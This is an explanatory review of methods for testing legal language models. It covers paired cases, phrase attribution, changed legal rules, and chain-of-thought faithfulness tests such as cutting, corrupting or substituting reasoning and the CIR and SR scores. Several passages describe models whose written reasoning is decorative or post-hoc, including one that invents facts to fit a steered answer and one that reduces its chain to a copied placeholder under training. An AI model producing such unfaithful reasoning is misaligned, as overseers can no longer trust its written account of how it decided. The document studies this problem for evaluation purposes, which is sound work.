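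Training on one-failure cases helped a lot, because a network that ignored a condition now got a noticeable share of its training cases wrong. It cost a little accuracy on ordinary cases with the small training set and almost none with the large one. More data of the ordinary kind helped much less. Networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases still did worse on every dedicated test than networks trained on 2,400 one-failure cases. For a developer with a limited budget for legal annotation, this suggests spending it on cases that isolate a condition. (A later section discusses paired cases as part of a training reward.)

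Individual outputs revealed errors that a percentage score does not show. After one-failure training, Bench-Capon's networks responded to age, but they began accepting women at about 45 and men at about 50, both 15 years too low. In the replication, networks trained on 50,000 one-failure cases learned the right thresholds. Tests of a legal rule that contains a number, such as a deadline or a spending limit, therefore need cases just below and just above that number.

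Results from a simplified version of the benefit support this explanation. Steging and colleagues kept only the age and distance conditions and removed the irrelevant numbers. Networks trained on ordinary cases then scored about 98% or more on both dedicated tests. An ineligible applicant could now fail at most two conditions, so another failed condition was less likely to hide the one being tested. The networks had been able to learn both conditions, but the original training data did little to reward learning them.

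### A tort rule with one neglected condition

The same study includes a real rule on when someone must repair the damage caused by a wrongful act, taken from articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code. Among other conditions, the act must be unlawful and imputable to the person. An act is imputable if it was the person's fault, or if the law or common opinion makes the person answerable for it. Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. There is a duty to repair in 112 of them.

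Networks trained on a large set containing every possible case learned the rule perfectly or almost perfectly. Since real training data is never complete, the researchers also trained networks on only 500 cases, covering about 35% of the possibilities. These networks were still 98% to 99% accurate on similar cases. On a set of 128 cases in which only imputability varied, they were 91% to 94% accurate.

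The networks' overall accuracy of 91% to 94% is only a few points above the 87.5% that a network would score by ignoring imputability completely, because the person's act was imputable in 112 of the 128 cases. All the trained networks' errors fell on the other 16. Steging and colleagues report an average output of 0.875 on those 16, where the right output is 0, and conclude that the networks wrongly found a duty to repair in 87.5% of them. That percentage is probably a little too high, because the overall accuracy implies errors on about half to three-quarters of the 16. Their conclusion that the networks largely ignored imputability is fair on either figure.

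The composition of the training set explains why. Of the 912 possible cases with no duty to repair, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A set of 500 with an even split of outcomes would contain about four of them, so ignoring the condition would lower accuracy on ordinary cases by less than one percentage point. A developer can count such cases for any rule before training begins. If very few depend on a condition, it will have little effect on the training signal or the overall accuracy.

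All of these networks received facts already sorted into columns and learned from labeled examples. Their results are evidence that a network can be highly accurate without learning a legal condition. Because the networks wrote no reasoning, the results have no bearing on whether a model's written reasoning drives its answers.

### Language models under changed cases

Language models can show the same gap between familiar and slightly changed problems. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) describes models trained on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The models solved their training puzzles almost perfectly but failed when the puzzles changed slightly. The same training also consistently improved their performance on puzzles they had not seen, so the researchers concluded that the models had learned to reason about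 the puzzles to some extent as well as memorizing them. A failed pair in a legal test therefore shows that the model does not apply the rule reliably, though it may still have learned part of it.

Scoring the parts of a legal task separately can also show where current models fail. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang and Gray (2025) tested reasoning models on deciding whether an earlier case differs from the present one in a way that matters, a skill central to American law. The models had to identify the differences between two cases, then analyze how other facts supported or weakened the argument from each difference, and finally judge which differences were significant. Accuracy was high at the first stage, between 64.82% and 92.09% at the second, and between 11.46% and 33.99% at the third. A benchmark made only of first-stage questions would have missed the low accuracy at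 the third stage.

### Breaking a verdict into phrases

Paired cases show which facts change an answer, but a tester has to guess in advance which facts to change. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the influence of every important phrase in a case, alone and in combination. In one case, taken from a Chinese criminal judgment, Andy chased Charlie with an axe after an argument and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie died. Asked what crime Andy had committed, SaulLM-7B, a legal model trained on English texts, answered "assault", and BAI-Law-13B, trained on Chinese ones, answered "intentional injury". Chen and colleagues accept both answers as correct under the laws of the respective countries.

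The method starts with ten phrases that senior legal experts picked from the case. Each can be visible to the model or masked, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the text. For each version the researchers recorded a score v for the verdict, which is the log-odds the model assigned to its words. They then divided the scores into contributions from groups of phrases. An "AND" interaction contributes only when every phrase in the group is visible, and an "OR" interaction contributes when at least one is. For a group S, the AND contribution is

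$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{and}}(T)$$

where T runs over all the subsets of S and v_and is the part of the score assigned to AND interactions.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the score for "assault" is 0 with both "bit" and "slightly injured" masked, 1 with only "bit" visible, 0.5 with only "slightly injured" visible, and 2 with both visible. If we treat the whole score as AND interactions, "bit" contributes 1 on its own and "slightly injured" contributes 0.5. The pair contributes 2 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, the extra score that appears only when both are visible.

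Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labeled each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. For Andy's verdict, "bit" and "with an axe" were relevant, "morning" was irrelevant, and "with a shovel" and "death" were forbidden because they described what Bob did. An AND interaction counted as reliable if it included at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The researchers divided each OR interaction equally among its phrases and counted the relevant phrases' shares as reliable. The final measure is the total size of the reliable contributions, ignoring signs, divided by the total size of all contributions.

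The figure for the axe-and-shovel case was 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. In SaulLM, "slightly injured" added 0.47 to the score for assault and "bit" 0.33. "With a shovel" added 0.93, although the shovel was Bob's. The researchers applied the method to two general models and two legal ones, using 100 cases from each of five datasets. They found that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the verdict. Most of the total effect came from single phrases and small groups of phrases, and more than about 60% of it canceled out because some interactions raised the score while others lowered it.

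### How far the phrase evidence goes

Chen and colleagues support their method with a theorem that the interactions reproduce the model's score exactly on all 1,024 masked versions. This exact match is weaker support than it seems, because the proof, given in an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), only rearranges sums and works for any scoring function. A table of 1,024 random numbers would have an equally exact decomposition. The researchers also chose to divide each score between AND and OR interactions in the way that kept the total size of the interactions small. Other divisions would fit just as exactly and could give a different percentage. Their claim that a few interactions account for most of the score is a better argument, since random numbers would not normally allow this. Even so, a short description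 of a model's behavior need not match the steps inside it, and Chen and colleagues write only that the theorem "partially guarantees" that the interactions do.

The rules for counting reliable effects also produce some odd results. In the axe-and-shovel case, the largest single effect reported for SaulLM is −1.04 for "death". This effect counts as unreliable, but it lowered the score for assault, so it can't be a bad reason for reaching that verdict. It may still reflect confusion about who killed Charlie. A more serious problem is that the measure counts an entire AND interaction as unreliable if it contains a forbidden phrase. Deciding what Andy did means keeping his acts apart from Bob's, and a model that did this well might need to combine "with an axe" and "with a shovel", which the measure would count as unreliable.

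A high percentage of reliable effects does not guarantee that a verdict rests on the legal rule either. In another case, two men followed Andy home at night, held a knife and took his belongings. SaulLM's verdict for the two men was robbery when the text described Andy as a judge, but "not mentioned" when the researchers made him a volunteer. More than 80% of the effects were reliable in both versions, partly because an interaction between Andy's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" counted as reliable when only "belongings" was a relevant phrase. The interaction contributed 0.22 for the judge and 0.06 for the volunteer.

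Changing the victim's occupation provides the more convincing evidence in this case, and it needs no decomposition. The victim's job is irrelevant to whether someone committed robbery. However, the verdict stayed at robbery when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, and changed when the victim was a programmer. The model's right answer when the victim was a judge therefore did not rest on the legal rule. This is one case, translated from Chinese, and one small model, so it is weak evidence of how common the fault is.

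Because small groups of phrases accounted for most of the effect, Chen and colleagues argue that their finding challenges the assumption that language models are capable of long chains of reasoning. Their scores can't support that claim, since the formula for v measures how likely a model is to produce the verdict's words directly after the case, with no reasoning chain in between. One of the four models was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which normally writes at length before it answers, and the method did not measure what that writing would have contributed. All four models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The results are best read as evidence that small models' direct answers are often sensitive to phrases that should not matter.

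### Keeping the facts and changing the rule

A tester can also leave the facts alone and change the law. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker (2026) used the fact that American states sometimes answer the same legal question differently. A rule most states follow should appear often in a model's training data, a rule few states follow less often, and a rule the researchers made up hardly at all. A model that applies whatever rule it is given should do equally well with all three.

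The tests covered damages, hearsay and agreements not to compete with a former employer. Each area had between 8 and 12 straightforward fact patterns, designed so that the choice of rule changes the outcome. Every prompt gave the model the same instruction, to act as a legal expert answering an exam question.

In the wet-floor case, an invented rule might make every remark made outside court hearsay, whatever the lawyer wants to prove with it. A remark used to show that the manager had been warned would then be hearsay. A model that answers "not hearsay" is probably still using the familiar definition. Paired cases under the real rule would not reveal this, because the familiar definition gives the correct answer in those cases.

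Doyle and Tucker report that models did best with majority rules, worst with minority rules, and in between with hypothetical ones. The gap between majority rules and the rest suggests that performance depends partly on similarity to the training data. But if familiarity were the only factor, models would do worst with hypothetical rules. Doyle and Tucker suggest that a more common rule interferes with a less common one that contradicts it.

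This is plausible, but a hypothetical rule can contradict the majority rule just as directly. Perhaps an obviously invented rule makes a model read the question more carefully, while a minority rule resembles the usual one enough to trigger the usual answer. The three kinds of rule may also differ in how hard they are to apply. With about ten fact patterns in an area, one error in a single run changes accuracy by about ten percentage points, so a larger set is needed to confirm the order of minority and hypothetical rules.

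Benchmarks built from common legal materials probably overstate how well models reason about law, as Doyle and Tucker conclude. Testers can instead write new rules, which can't have been in the training data. *CrossLex* (2026) takes a related approach with 55 legal issues that arise in China, California and Germany. It records the rule in each place and builds wrong answer options from typical mistakes, such as swapping one jurisdiction's rule for another's. When a model chooses one of these options, the tester learns which rule it probably followed.

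### Paired cases when the model writes its reasoning

Even when a model writes a reasoning chain, all of these tests score only its answers. If it passes every hearsay pair, its answers rest on the rule, but the pairs can't show whether it applied the rule in its written argument or before writing anything.

A model can fail a pair even when its chain drives its answer. For example, a model that follows the false rule about written statements fails the pair about purpose because it relies on its chain. If the tester concluded that the answer didn't depend on the chain, the developer would try to strengthen the link between them, when the actual problem is that the chain misstates the law.

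Comparing the two chains of a pair can occasionally show whether the reasoning determines the answers. If a model writes the same general remarks about hearsay in both versions and then gives opposite, correct answers, the chain can't account for the difference, which must come from the facts in the question. Usually the chains will differ because the facts do. One may discuss a warning and the other the truth of the remark, and each may lead naturally to its answer. A tester then has to alter the chain itself, for example by cutting it short, and see whether the answer changes.

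## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the answer

To test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers change the reasoning, keep the question the same and check whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set out most of the tests that later studies build on. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, none of them specifically legal.

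The tests are easiest to follow on a short chain. A model might write these four sentences about the first version of the wet-floor case and then answer "not hearsay":

1. An out-of-court remark is hearsay only if a party offers it to prove what it asserts.
2. The customer spoke in the shop, which is out of court.
3. The lawyer offers the remark to show that the manager had a warning.
4. It was a warning whether or not the floor was really wet.

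### Forcing a direct answer

The simplest test is to remove the chain of reasoning. The tester makes the model answer immediately, for example by inserting the opening answer tag right after the question, and compares this direct answer with the usual one. If the two differ, the usual answer depended on something about writing the chain. If they agree, the model could have reached that answer without the chain, although a different chain might still have changed the answer.

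The comparison has to match each answer given with written reasoning to the answer given without it, because overall accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service examination, Lanham and colleagues measured 42% accuracy without a chain of thought and 43% with one. Yet LogiQA ranked second of eight question sets in their tests of how much the answers depended on the chain. The chains were changing many answers, about as often for the worse as for the better.

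A chain might also help only because a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers. To check this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chains with rows of dots. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight sets, so the benefit in that model came from the content of the chains. A tester should repeat the check on newer models. A model trained always to reason first may also make mistakes when it has to answer at once, so a changed direct answer is weaker evidence than an unchanged one.

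### Cutting the chain early

Lanham and colleagues tested when a model settles on its answer by cutting each chain of reasoning after every sentence, asking for an answer each time, and recording how often it matched the answer after the full chain. The answers with the full chain and with no chain differed more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary and grade-school science questions.

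With the wet-floor chain, a model might answer "hearsay" if we cut it after sentence 1 or 2 and "not hearsay" if we cut it later. Its answer then depends on the lawyer's purpose, as the law requires. If the model answers "not hearsay" after every cut, even when no reasoning is left, it had that answer before it wrote anything.

Many chains end by stating their conclusion, and Lanham and colleagues noticed that their model almost always did this. If the answer changes only when the last sentence is present, the model may be copying that conclusion, and the argument before it may have had no effect. A tester should therefore delete the stated conclusion before making the cuts.

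Low dependence on the written reasoning partly reflects how easy the question is for the model. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, dependence fell with larger models and easier sums. A large model applying a two-part rule such as hearsay may well show low dependence on these tests even if nothing went wrong in its training.

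### Corrupting a step

Besides cutting text from the chain, a tester can put an error into it, for example by rewriting sentence 3 as "The lawyer offers the remark to show that the floor was wet." A model that relies on the sentence should now answer "hearsay".

Lanham and colleagues insert an error into the reasoning and let the model continue from there to the end of a new chain. An unchanged answer can then mean either that the model did not use the text or that it corrected the mistake. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead corrupts one step and deletes everything after it. The model then cannot correct the error in writing, but it also loses the later steps, so a fair comparison uses a clean chain cut at the same place. The study tests only questions the model had answered correctly, which suits the problem here because reasoning that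 does not drive the answer is a worry mainly when the answer is right.

The tester has to corrupt a step that matters to the answer, because a sound model will give the same answer if the customer is only moved to another aisle. The tester also needs a harmless change as a control, since any rewording can disturb a model a little. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) gives instructions for both kinds of change in mathematics. A language model either rewords the chain without losing any information or adds a next step that sounds plausible but is wrong. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording the chains barely affected accuracy.

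The format of the reasoning affects these results. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compares ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning with reasoning that splits the question into smaller ones. Corrupting the reasoning changed the model's answer much more often when the question had been split. A legal rule with several conditions divides naturally into smaller questions, but nobody seems to have tried the comparison on legal questions.

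### Substituting a chain for the opposite outcome

The most drastic change is to replace the whole chain with one that argues for the other result. The tester could keep the first version of the wet-floor question and paste in the model's chain from the second version, where the lawyer wants to prove that the floor was wet. The tester has to remove the chain's stated conclusion, for the same reason as before.

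*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on fact-checking, using LLaDA, a model that can fill in words in any order instead of from left to right. The researchers first inserted a wrong verdict and had the model write a justification around it. The justification supported the wrong verdict with faulty logic in 37% of cases and with invented facts in 13%. They then gave the model these bad justifications and had it fill in only the verdict. The verdict depended strongly on the justification, even though in normal use the verdict was settled within the first few steps of writing.

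An answer that settles early will survive most cuts to the written reasoning, but it may still change when the model reads an argument for the opposite side. A tester who only cuts the reasoning would miss that. This result comes from an unusual type of model, so it shows that an answer can both settle early and change in response to an opposing argument, but not that this is common.

In law, a model may be right not to follow a substituted chain of reasoning. If the chain says the lawyer wants to prove the floor was wet and the question says otherwise, a careful reader goes by the question. Letting the model write a few more sentences before it answers can help distinguish this from ignoring the chain, since the model may explicitly correct the error.

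Testers who can see a model's internal activity can also check it for an early answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a linear probe could predict the final answer from the model's internal state before the chain of thought began. Pushing that state in the direction the probe had found made the model change its answer, and the model then sometimes invented facts in its chain of thought to fit the new answer. Like any sign of an early answer, the probe's result doesn't show whether the model used a rule or a shortcut.

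### Causal Importance of Reasoning

Yu and colleagues turn the cutting test into a number, which they call Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let y be the answer the model gave after its full chain of T tokens. The tester cuts the chain after k tokens, makes the model answer, and records p_k, the probability it now gives to y. The probability after the full chain is p_T. CIR is the average distance between the two:

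$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has just two outcomes, "the model answers y" and "it answers something else". With m as the midpoint of p and r,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, r) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(p, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(r, m), \qquad D(a, b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

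Cutting the chain at every token takes a lot of compute, so this example uses ten cuts, one after each tenth of the chain, with the last leaving it whole. If the probability of "not hearsay" is 0.95 at all ten cuts, every distance is 0 and so is CIR. In a second case, the probability is 0.5 at the first eight cuts and 0.95 at the last two. For each of the first eight, the midpoint of 0.5 and 0.95 is 0.725, and the two D terms are 0.113 and 0.172, which average to a distance of 0.142. The last two distances are 0, so CIR is 8 × 0.142 / 10, or about 0.11.

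| Probability of the final answer at the ten cuts | CIR |
|---|---|
| 0.95 throughout | 0 |
| 0.5 at two cuts, then 0.95 at eight | 0.03 |
| 0.5 at eight cuts, then 0.95 at two | 0.11 |
| 0.05 at eight cuts, then 0.95 at two | 0.40 |
| 0 at eight cuts, then 0.95 at two | 0.47 |

The second row could describe a good legal argument, in which the model settles the answer by stating the rule and the lawyer's purpose within the first three tenths of its chain, then explains it for several paragraphs. Its CIR is close to zero because the score is an average over the length of the chain, so a tester should look at the ten probabilities as well as the CIR.

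The score also depends on the kind of question. On a yes-or-no question, a model that learns nothing from a cut chain will often be at even odds. The largest possible distance from even odds is to certainty, JS(0.5, 1), so the score can't exceed about 0.22 however much the answer depends on the chain. When cut chains give no information, the limit is about 0.38 for a question with four options and about 0.69 for one whose answer is an open-ended number. A yes-or-no question can score above 0.22 only if the cut chains favour the wrong answer, as in the fourth row.

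Yu and colleagues preferred tasks with many possible answers. They count tasks with a CIR below 0.1 in one analysis and treat anything below 0.15 as low in another, but neither threshold carries over to law. In the third row of the table, the chain takes a model from a coin toss to near certainty, yet its score of 0.11 would still count as low under the 0.15 threshold. Yu and colleagues also don't state the base of their logarithm. With base 2 instead of natural logarithms, every value here would be 1.44 times as large, and 0.11 would become 0.16. The safest use of CIR on legal questions is to compare a model's scores on the same questions before and after training.

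Yu and colleagues interpret a CIR of 0 as meaning that the answer depends only on the question. That is a little too strong, because the score is based only on cutting the chain. The LLaDA experiment shows how a verdict can settle early and still respond to a different justification. A chain is fully decorative only if the answer also stays the same when the chain is corrupted or replaced.

### Sufficiency of Reasoning

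Their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), concerns the reader of the chain. A program first deletes the model's answer wherever it appears word for word, which turns the chain t into t′. A second language model, the verifier, then tries to work out the answer twice, once from the question q together with t′ and once from t′ alone:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \mathbf{1}\left[a(q, t') = a(t')\right]$$

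Here a(q, t′) and a(t′) are the verifier's answers with and without the question, and SR is 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. A match means the chain contained enough to reach the answer without the question. The verifier's instructions are to follow the chain exactly, use no outside knowledge and report if it can't find an answer. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the verifier. They also tried GPT-4.1 mini, and the changes in SR over training correlated at 0.97 between the two, so the choice between them made little difference.

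The formula compares the verifier's two answers with each other, not with the answer from the model under test, so a muddled chain that leads the verifier to the same wrong answer both times scores 1.

SR has further problems with legal questions. A verifier that guesses between "liable" and "not liable" will agree with itself about half the time, so a score of 0.5 may reflect only chance. The deletion step can also damage a legal argument. If the answer is "hearsay", the program removes that word from the model's statement of the rule as well as its conclusion. And if the answer is a letter, the verifier can't recover it without seeing the options. A legal version of SR would need answers written out in words, a deletion step that removes only the conclusion, and a chance level reported next to the score.

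### Outcome-only training on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues used the two measures to track Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, during outcome-only training. The 40 tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can score, and included rotating a grid of numbers, solving small sudokus and finding the intersection of lines. The researchers trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 examples of each task, sampling eight responses per question and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

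CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. As expected from the derivation in an earlier section, rewarding right answers didn't reliably make the answer depend on the chain. But it didn't damage the reasoning in general, since there was no fall on about half of the tasks.

A chain with a low score can omit the intermediate steps. On the grid-manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the chain shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. A different model, Llama-3.2-3B, was trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki. By the end of training, its entire chain was "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from the instructions.

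To test whether the reasoning chains helped, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer directly, using the same tasks and settings. On tasks where the reasoning model finished with both CIR and SR below 0.15, reasoning made little difference, and the reasoning models ended 5.3 percentage points below the direct ones on average. Where either score was higher, the reasoning models ended 18 points above.

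The most persuasive finding in the study is that a model that never wrote a chain earned about as much reward, so the reward did little to favor useful chains. This finding doesn't rely on the details of either score. Reasoning could still have helped on eight of the low-scoring tasks, but outcome-only training failed to find it. Accuracy on those tasks was higher when the researchers gave the model some worked examples before the same training, as a later section describes.

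### When the scores rise

Yu and colleagues conclude that CIR and SR rise reliably only when training improves accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The evidence is fairly good for SR, whose gains correlate with gains in accuracy at 0.57 (p = 0.0001). It is weaker for CIR, because the correlation is only 0.17 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

The two statements about CIR could both be true, since a few tasks with very large gains could all have rising CIR while the other tasks show no pattern. But researchers drew the threshold from the same 40 points it describes, so it needs a test on new tasks. The additional results are mixed. CIR and performance were again not significantly correlated in the 7-billion-parameter version of the model (0.22, p = 0.26), but they were in the 1.5-billion-parameter version (0.59, p = 0.0003).

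The clearest improvement came on the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The 45-point gain in accuracy was slightly under the supposed threshold. Outcome-only training can evidently strengthen the link between reasoning and answer when a small model needs written steps to succeed.

Yu and colleagues print an example of the improved reasoning from this experiment, but they don't mention that it contains a mistake. The problem asks for the area enclosed by two V-shaped lines, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with corners that don't belong to the region, multiplies half of 6 by 1.5, and also gets 4.5. The reasoning is more detailed than before training, and a reader could recover the answer from it, but it is wrong. Neither CIR nor SR would detect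 this error, so they can't replace the tests of the rule in the previous section.

The study's setting differs from legal practice. The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were puzzles and mathematics. A low CIR may also mean only that the model had already applied the right steps internally. Yu and colleagues describe shortcuts on the grid task, but they mean ways to reach an answer without using the written steps, so their results don't rule out this possibility.

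The length of a chain can't replace these tests. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, length did correlate with CIR at 0.7, and a chain of almost no words can't contribute much. But in law, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues found in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* that reasoning models consistently wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones. They counted tokens and did not alter the chains, so their result doesn't show whether the extra text influenced anything. It is still a good reason not to treat the length of a legal argument as a sign that the model used it.

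### Legal experiments that come close

No study appears to have run these tests on a legal model before and after outcome-only training. The closest legal work changes either the text in the model's context when it answers or the legal question it must decide.

In *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, Calais, Santos and colleagues gave models a correct chain of reasoning one part at a time. They used 3,123 multiple-choice questions from the Brazilian bar exam, each with an explanation by a law professor. A language model sorted each explanation into facts, issue, rules, application and conclusion. The models under test received a form with these five fields, filled in any blank ones, and then chose an option. At each stage, the researchers filled in one more field with text from the professor's explanation. They also added a stage that gave only the name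 of the governing law, before the stage that gave its content.

The table shows accuracy for four of the 17 models and settings. Jurema-7B is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on Brazilian law.

| Expert text supplied | GPT-5.2 (high effort) | Gemma-3-27B | Jurema-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 61% | 59% | 49% |
| facts and issue | 94% | 66% | 63% | 51% |
| + name of the law | 96% | 67% | 59% | 51% |
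| + content of the rules | 99% | 88% | 70% | 66% |
| + application | 100% | 97% | 87% | 76% |
| + conclusion | 100% | 98% | 84% | 74% |

For the weaker models, nearly all of the improvement came from the rules and their application. The facts and issue helped little, probably because the question already contained them. The models must have used the text in the fields, since their answers would not have improved otherwise.

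That does not show that the models use their own reasoning. The expert text gave them law they may not have known, and the prompt told them to use it as a hint. Reasoning that a model writes itself adds no new information, and the model may treat it differently. Calais and colleagues never cut or corrupted what a model had written. Their materials would allow a much closer test, because the professors also explain why each wrong option fails. Researchers could turn those explanations into arguments for a wrong option and put them in the same fields, which would be the substitution test on real exam questions.

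Calais and colleagues' strictest score, Stable Accuracy, counts a question only if the model answers it correctly at every stage. It lowers the results of mid-sized models by up to 30 percentage points. The score helps rule out lucky guesses, because a model is unlikely to guess correctly at every stage. It is less useful for judging whether answers depend on the chain of reasoning, because a model that ignored all the supplied text but always answered correctly would get full marks. Another score records how many stages pass between a model's first right answer and its next wrong one. Zero means that the model never returned to a wrong answer, but among the other values, a lower one means that it did so sooner, although Calais and colleagues treat low values as stable.

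The comparison between Jurema-7B and the general Qwen model is the study's closest equivalent to a before-and-after test. Legal fine-tuning raised unaided accuracy by ten points, but it also made the model more likely to abandon a right answer when given more help. Jurema's accuracy fell from 63% to 59% when it was given the name of the governing law, then rose to 70% when given its content. The researchers examined questions where the name had misled Jurema but not the general models, and found that Jurema had usually misstated the rule. In one, it wrote that a judge could not reduce an excessive contractual penalty, although the Civil Code allows it. The false rule may have produced the wrong answer, but the examples alone can't establish that, since a model can also misstate a rule to fit an answer it has already chosen. Jurema's fine-tuning also did not use outcome-only reinforcement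 learning.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the legal authority that the model had to apply. For example, a model had to decide whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on private life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, on torture. The verdict changed in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 13.8% to 23.3% when only the wording of the question changed. The contract questions whose right answers were known to differ are a better guide, because two articles can have the same correct answer. The verdict changed in 50.0% to 66.7% of those cases, although each model was given only twelve.

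Sadhu and colleagues changed the question rather than the chain, so their test belongs with the tests of the rule. They also tried to find when a legal verdict settles. After each sentence of the chain, they read from the model's internal state which verdict it favoured, and marked the point after which this no longer changed. They then checked whether the legal authority appeared again in the chain after that point. With Llama-3.3-70B on United States Supreme Court cases, changing the legal category in the question changed the verdict 76.7% of the time, the highest figure in the study, but the category appeared again after the verdict had settled in only 10.0% of the model's chains. How often a chain mentions the law is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer depends on it.

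The timing results are harder to interpret. On the human rights cases, no model settled on a verdict before it named the article. This order might mean the law comes first in the models' reasoning, or it might reflect the prompt, which required every model to name its authority. Most did so in the opening sentence, and the first measurement came at the end of that sentence, too late to detect an earlier decision. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

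They also tested a version of Legal∆, the model that Dai and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on Chinese law. Its verdict changed in 33.3% of the human rights cases, near the bottom of the range for the general models, and in 70.0% of the Supreme Court cases, near the top. This version was reconstructed from published parts on the closest available base model, and Legal∆'s reward covers more than correct answers. The same model wasn't measured before training, so we can't tell from these figures how training affected the link between its reasoning and its verdicts.

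## Deciding when a right answer with decorative reasoning is acceptable

Suppose these tests show that a legal model's answers are right and its written arguments are legally sound, but that its answers stay the same whatever it writes. A practicing lawyer could fairly object that it should not matter what produced the answers, because a valid argument supports its conclusion whoever wrote it, and a reader who has checked the rule and the facts does not need to know anything about the writer. Courts and judges have long worked in ways that support this objection.

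### Right results on wrong grounds

In *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a settled rule that an appeal court must affirm a correct decision even if the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason". Gowran had received preferred shares as a dividend and sold them back to the company. The tax commissioner demanded more tax on the ground that the company had redeemed a taxable dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals upheld the demand on a different ground, that the dividend had changed Gowran's proportionate interest in the company. In the next court, the government added a third ground, that the shares had cost Gowran nothing and so the whole sale price was gain. The Supreme Court rejected the Board's ground but accepted the government's new one.

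This goes further than the objection needs, because the objection assumes valid reasons and the Board's reason was wrong. But the Board's result survived only because another court had worked out a correct ground itself. The nearest equivalent is a lawyer who solves the problem independently and finds that the model's answer agrees with hers. *Gowran* does not support accepting an answer that nobody has independently worked out.

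Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, gave the objection its best-known judicial support in *The Judgment Intuitive*. He wrote that in difficult cases he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. He drew on the legal scholar Max Radin, who had described judges as first deciding which way a case ought to go and then searching for a legal category to fit. On Hutcheson's account, the reasoning appears only in the opinion. In one patent case, he reached his decision by hunch and then wrote an opinion to support it. One lawyer had welcomed the hunch and the other had been impatient with such talk, but both sides accepted the result. Hutcheson had also known judges with very sound judgment whose decisions were hardly ever affirmed for the reasons they gave.

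An opinion written this way is close to decorative reasoning. Hutcheson's essay is a judge's playful account of his own mind, so it is weak evidence of how judges in general decide, and scholars still debate the matter. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) treats intuition as a skill that, when it is good, repeatedly guides a person to the correct path. *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch* (Berger, 2013) cites researchers who define intuition as the recognition of a pattern stored in memory, and explains that such recognition can mislead a judge as well as help. That definition also fits a model that matches new facts to familiar ones. If a hunch is pattern recognition, it is sensible to judge its reliability by its record, especially on cases that resemble familiar ones but differ in a decisive fact.

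A judge's hunch also has a safeguard that decorative reasoning lacks. Hutcheson's judge has to justify his hunch to himself, and he feels uncomfortable if he can't find a legal category that at least appears to support it, so he may abandon some hunches. When a model's reasoning is decorative, a problem that comes up while writing it can't change the answer.

### Agencies and the grounds they give

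American courts are stricter about the reasons government agencies give for their decisions than about the reasons lower courts give. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), officers and directors of a holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganize it. The Commission let other preferred shareholders convert their shares into stock in the new company, but made these managers surrender theirs for the purchase price plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that courts had established no such rule. The Commission might have defended the order as its own judgment about protecting investors, but it had not made that judgment when it acted. The Court considered only the grounds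 the Commission had given, and sent the case back.

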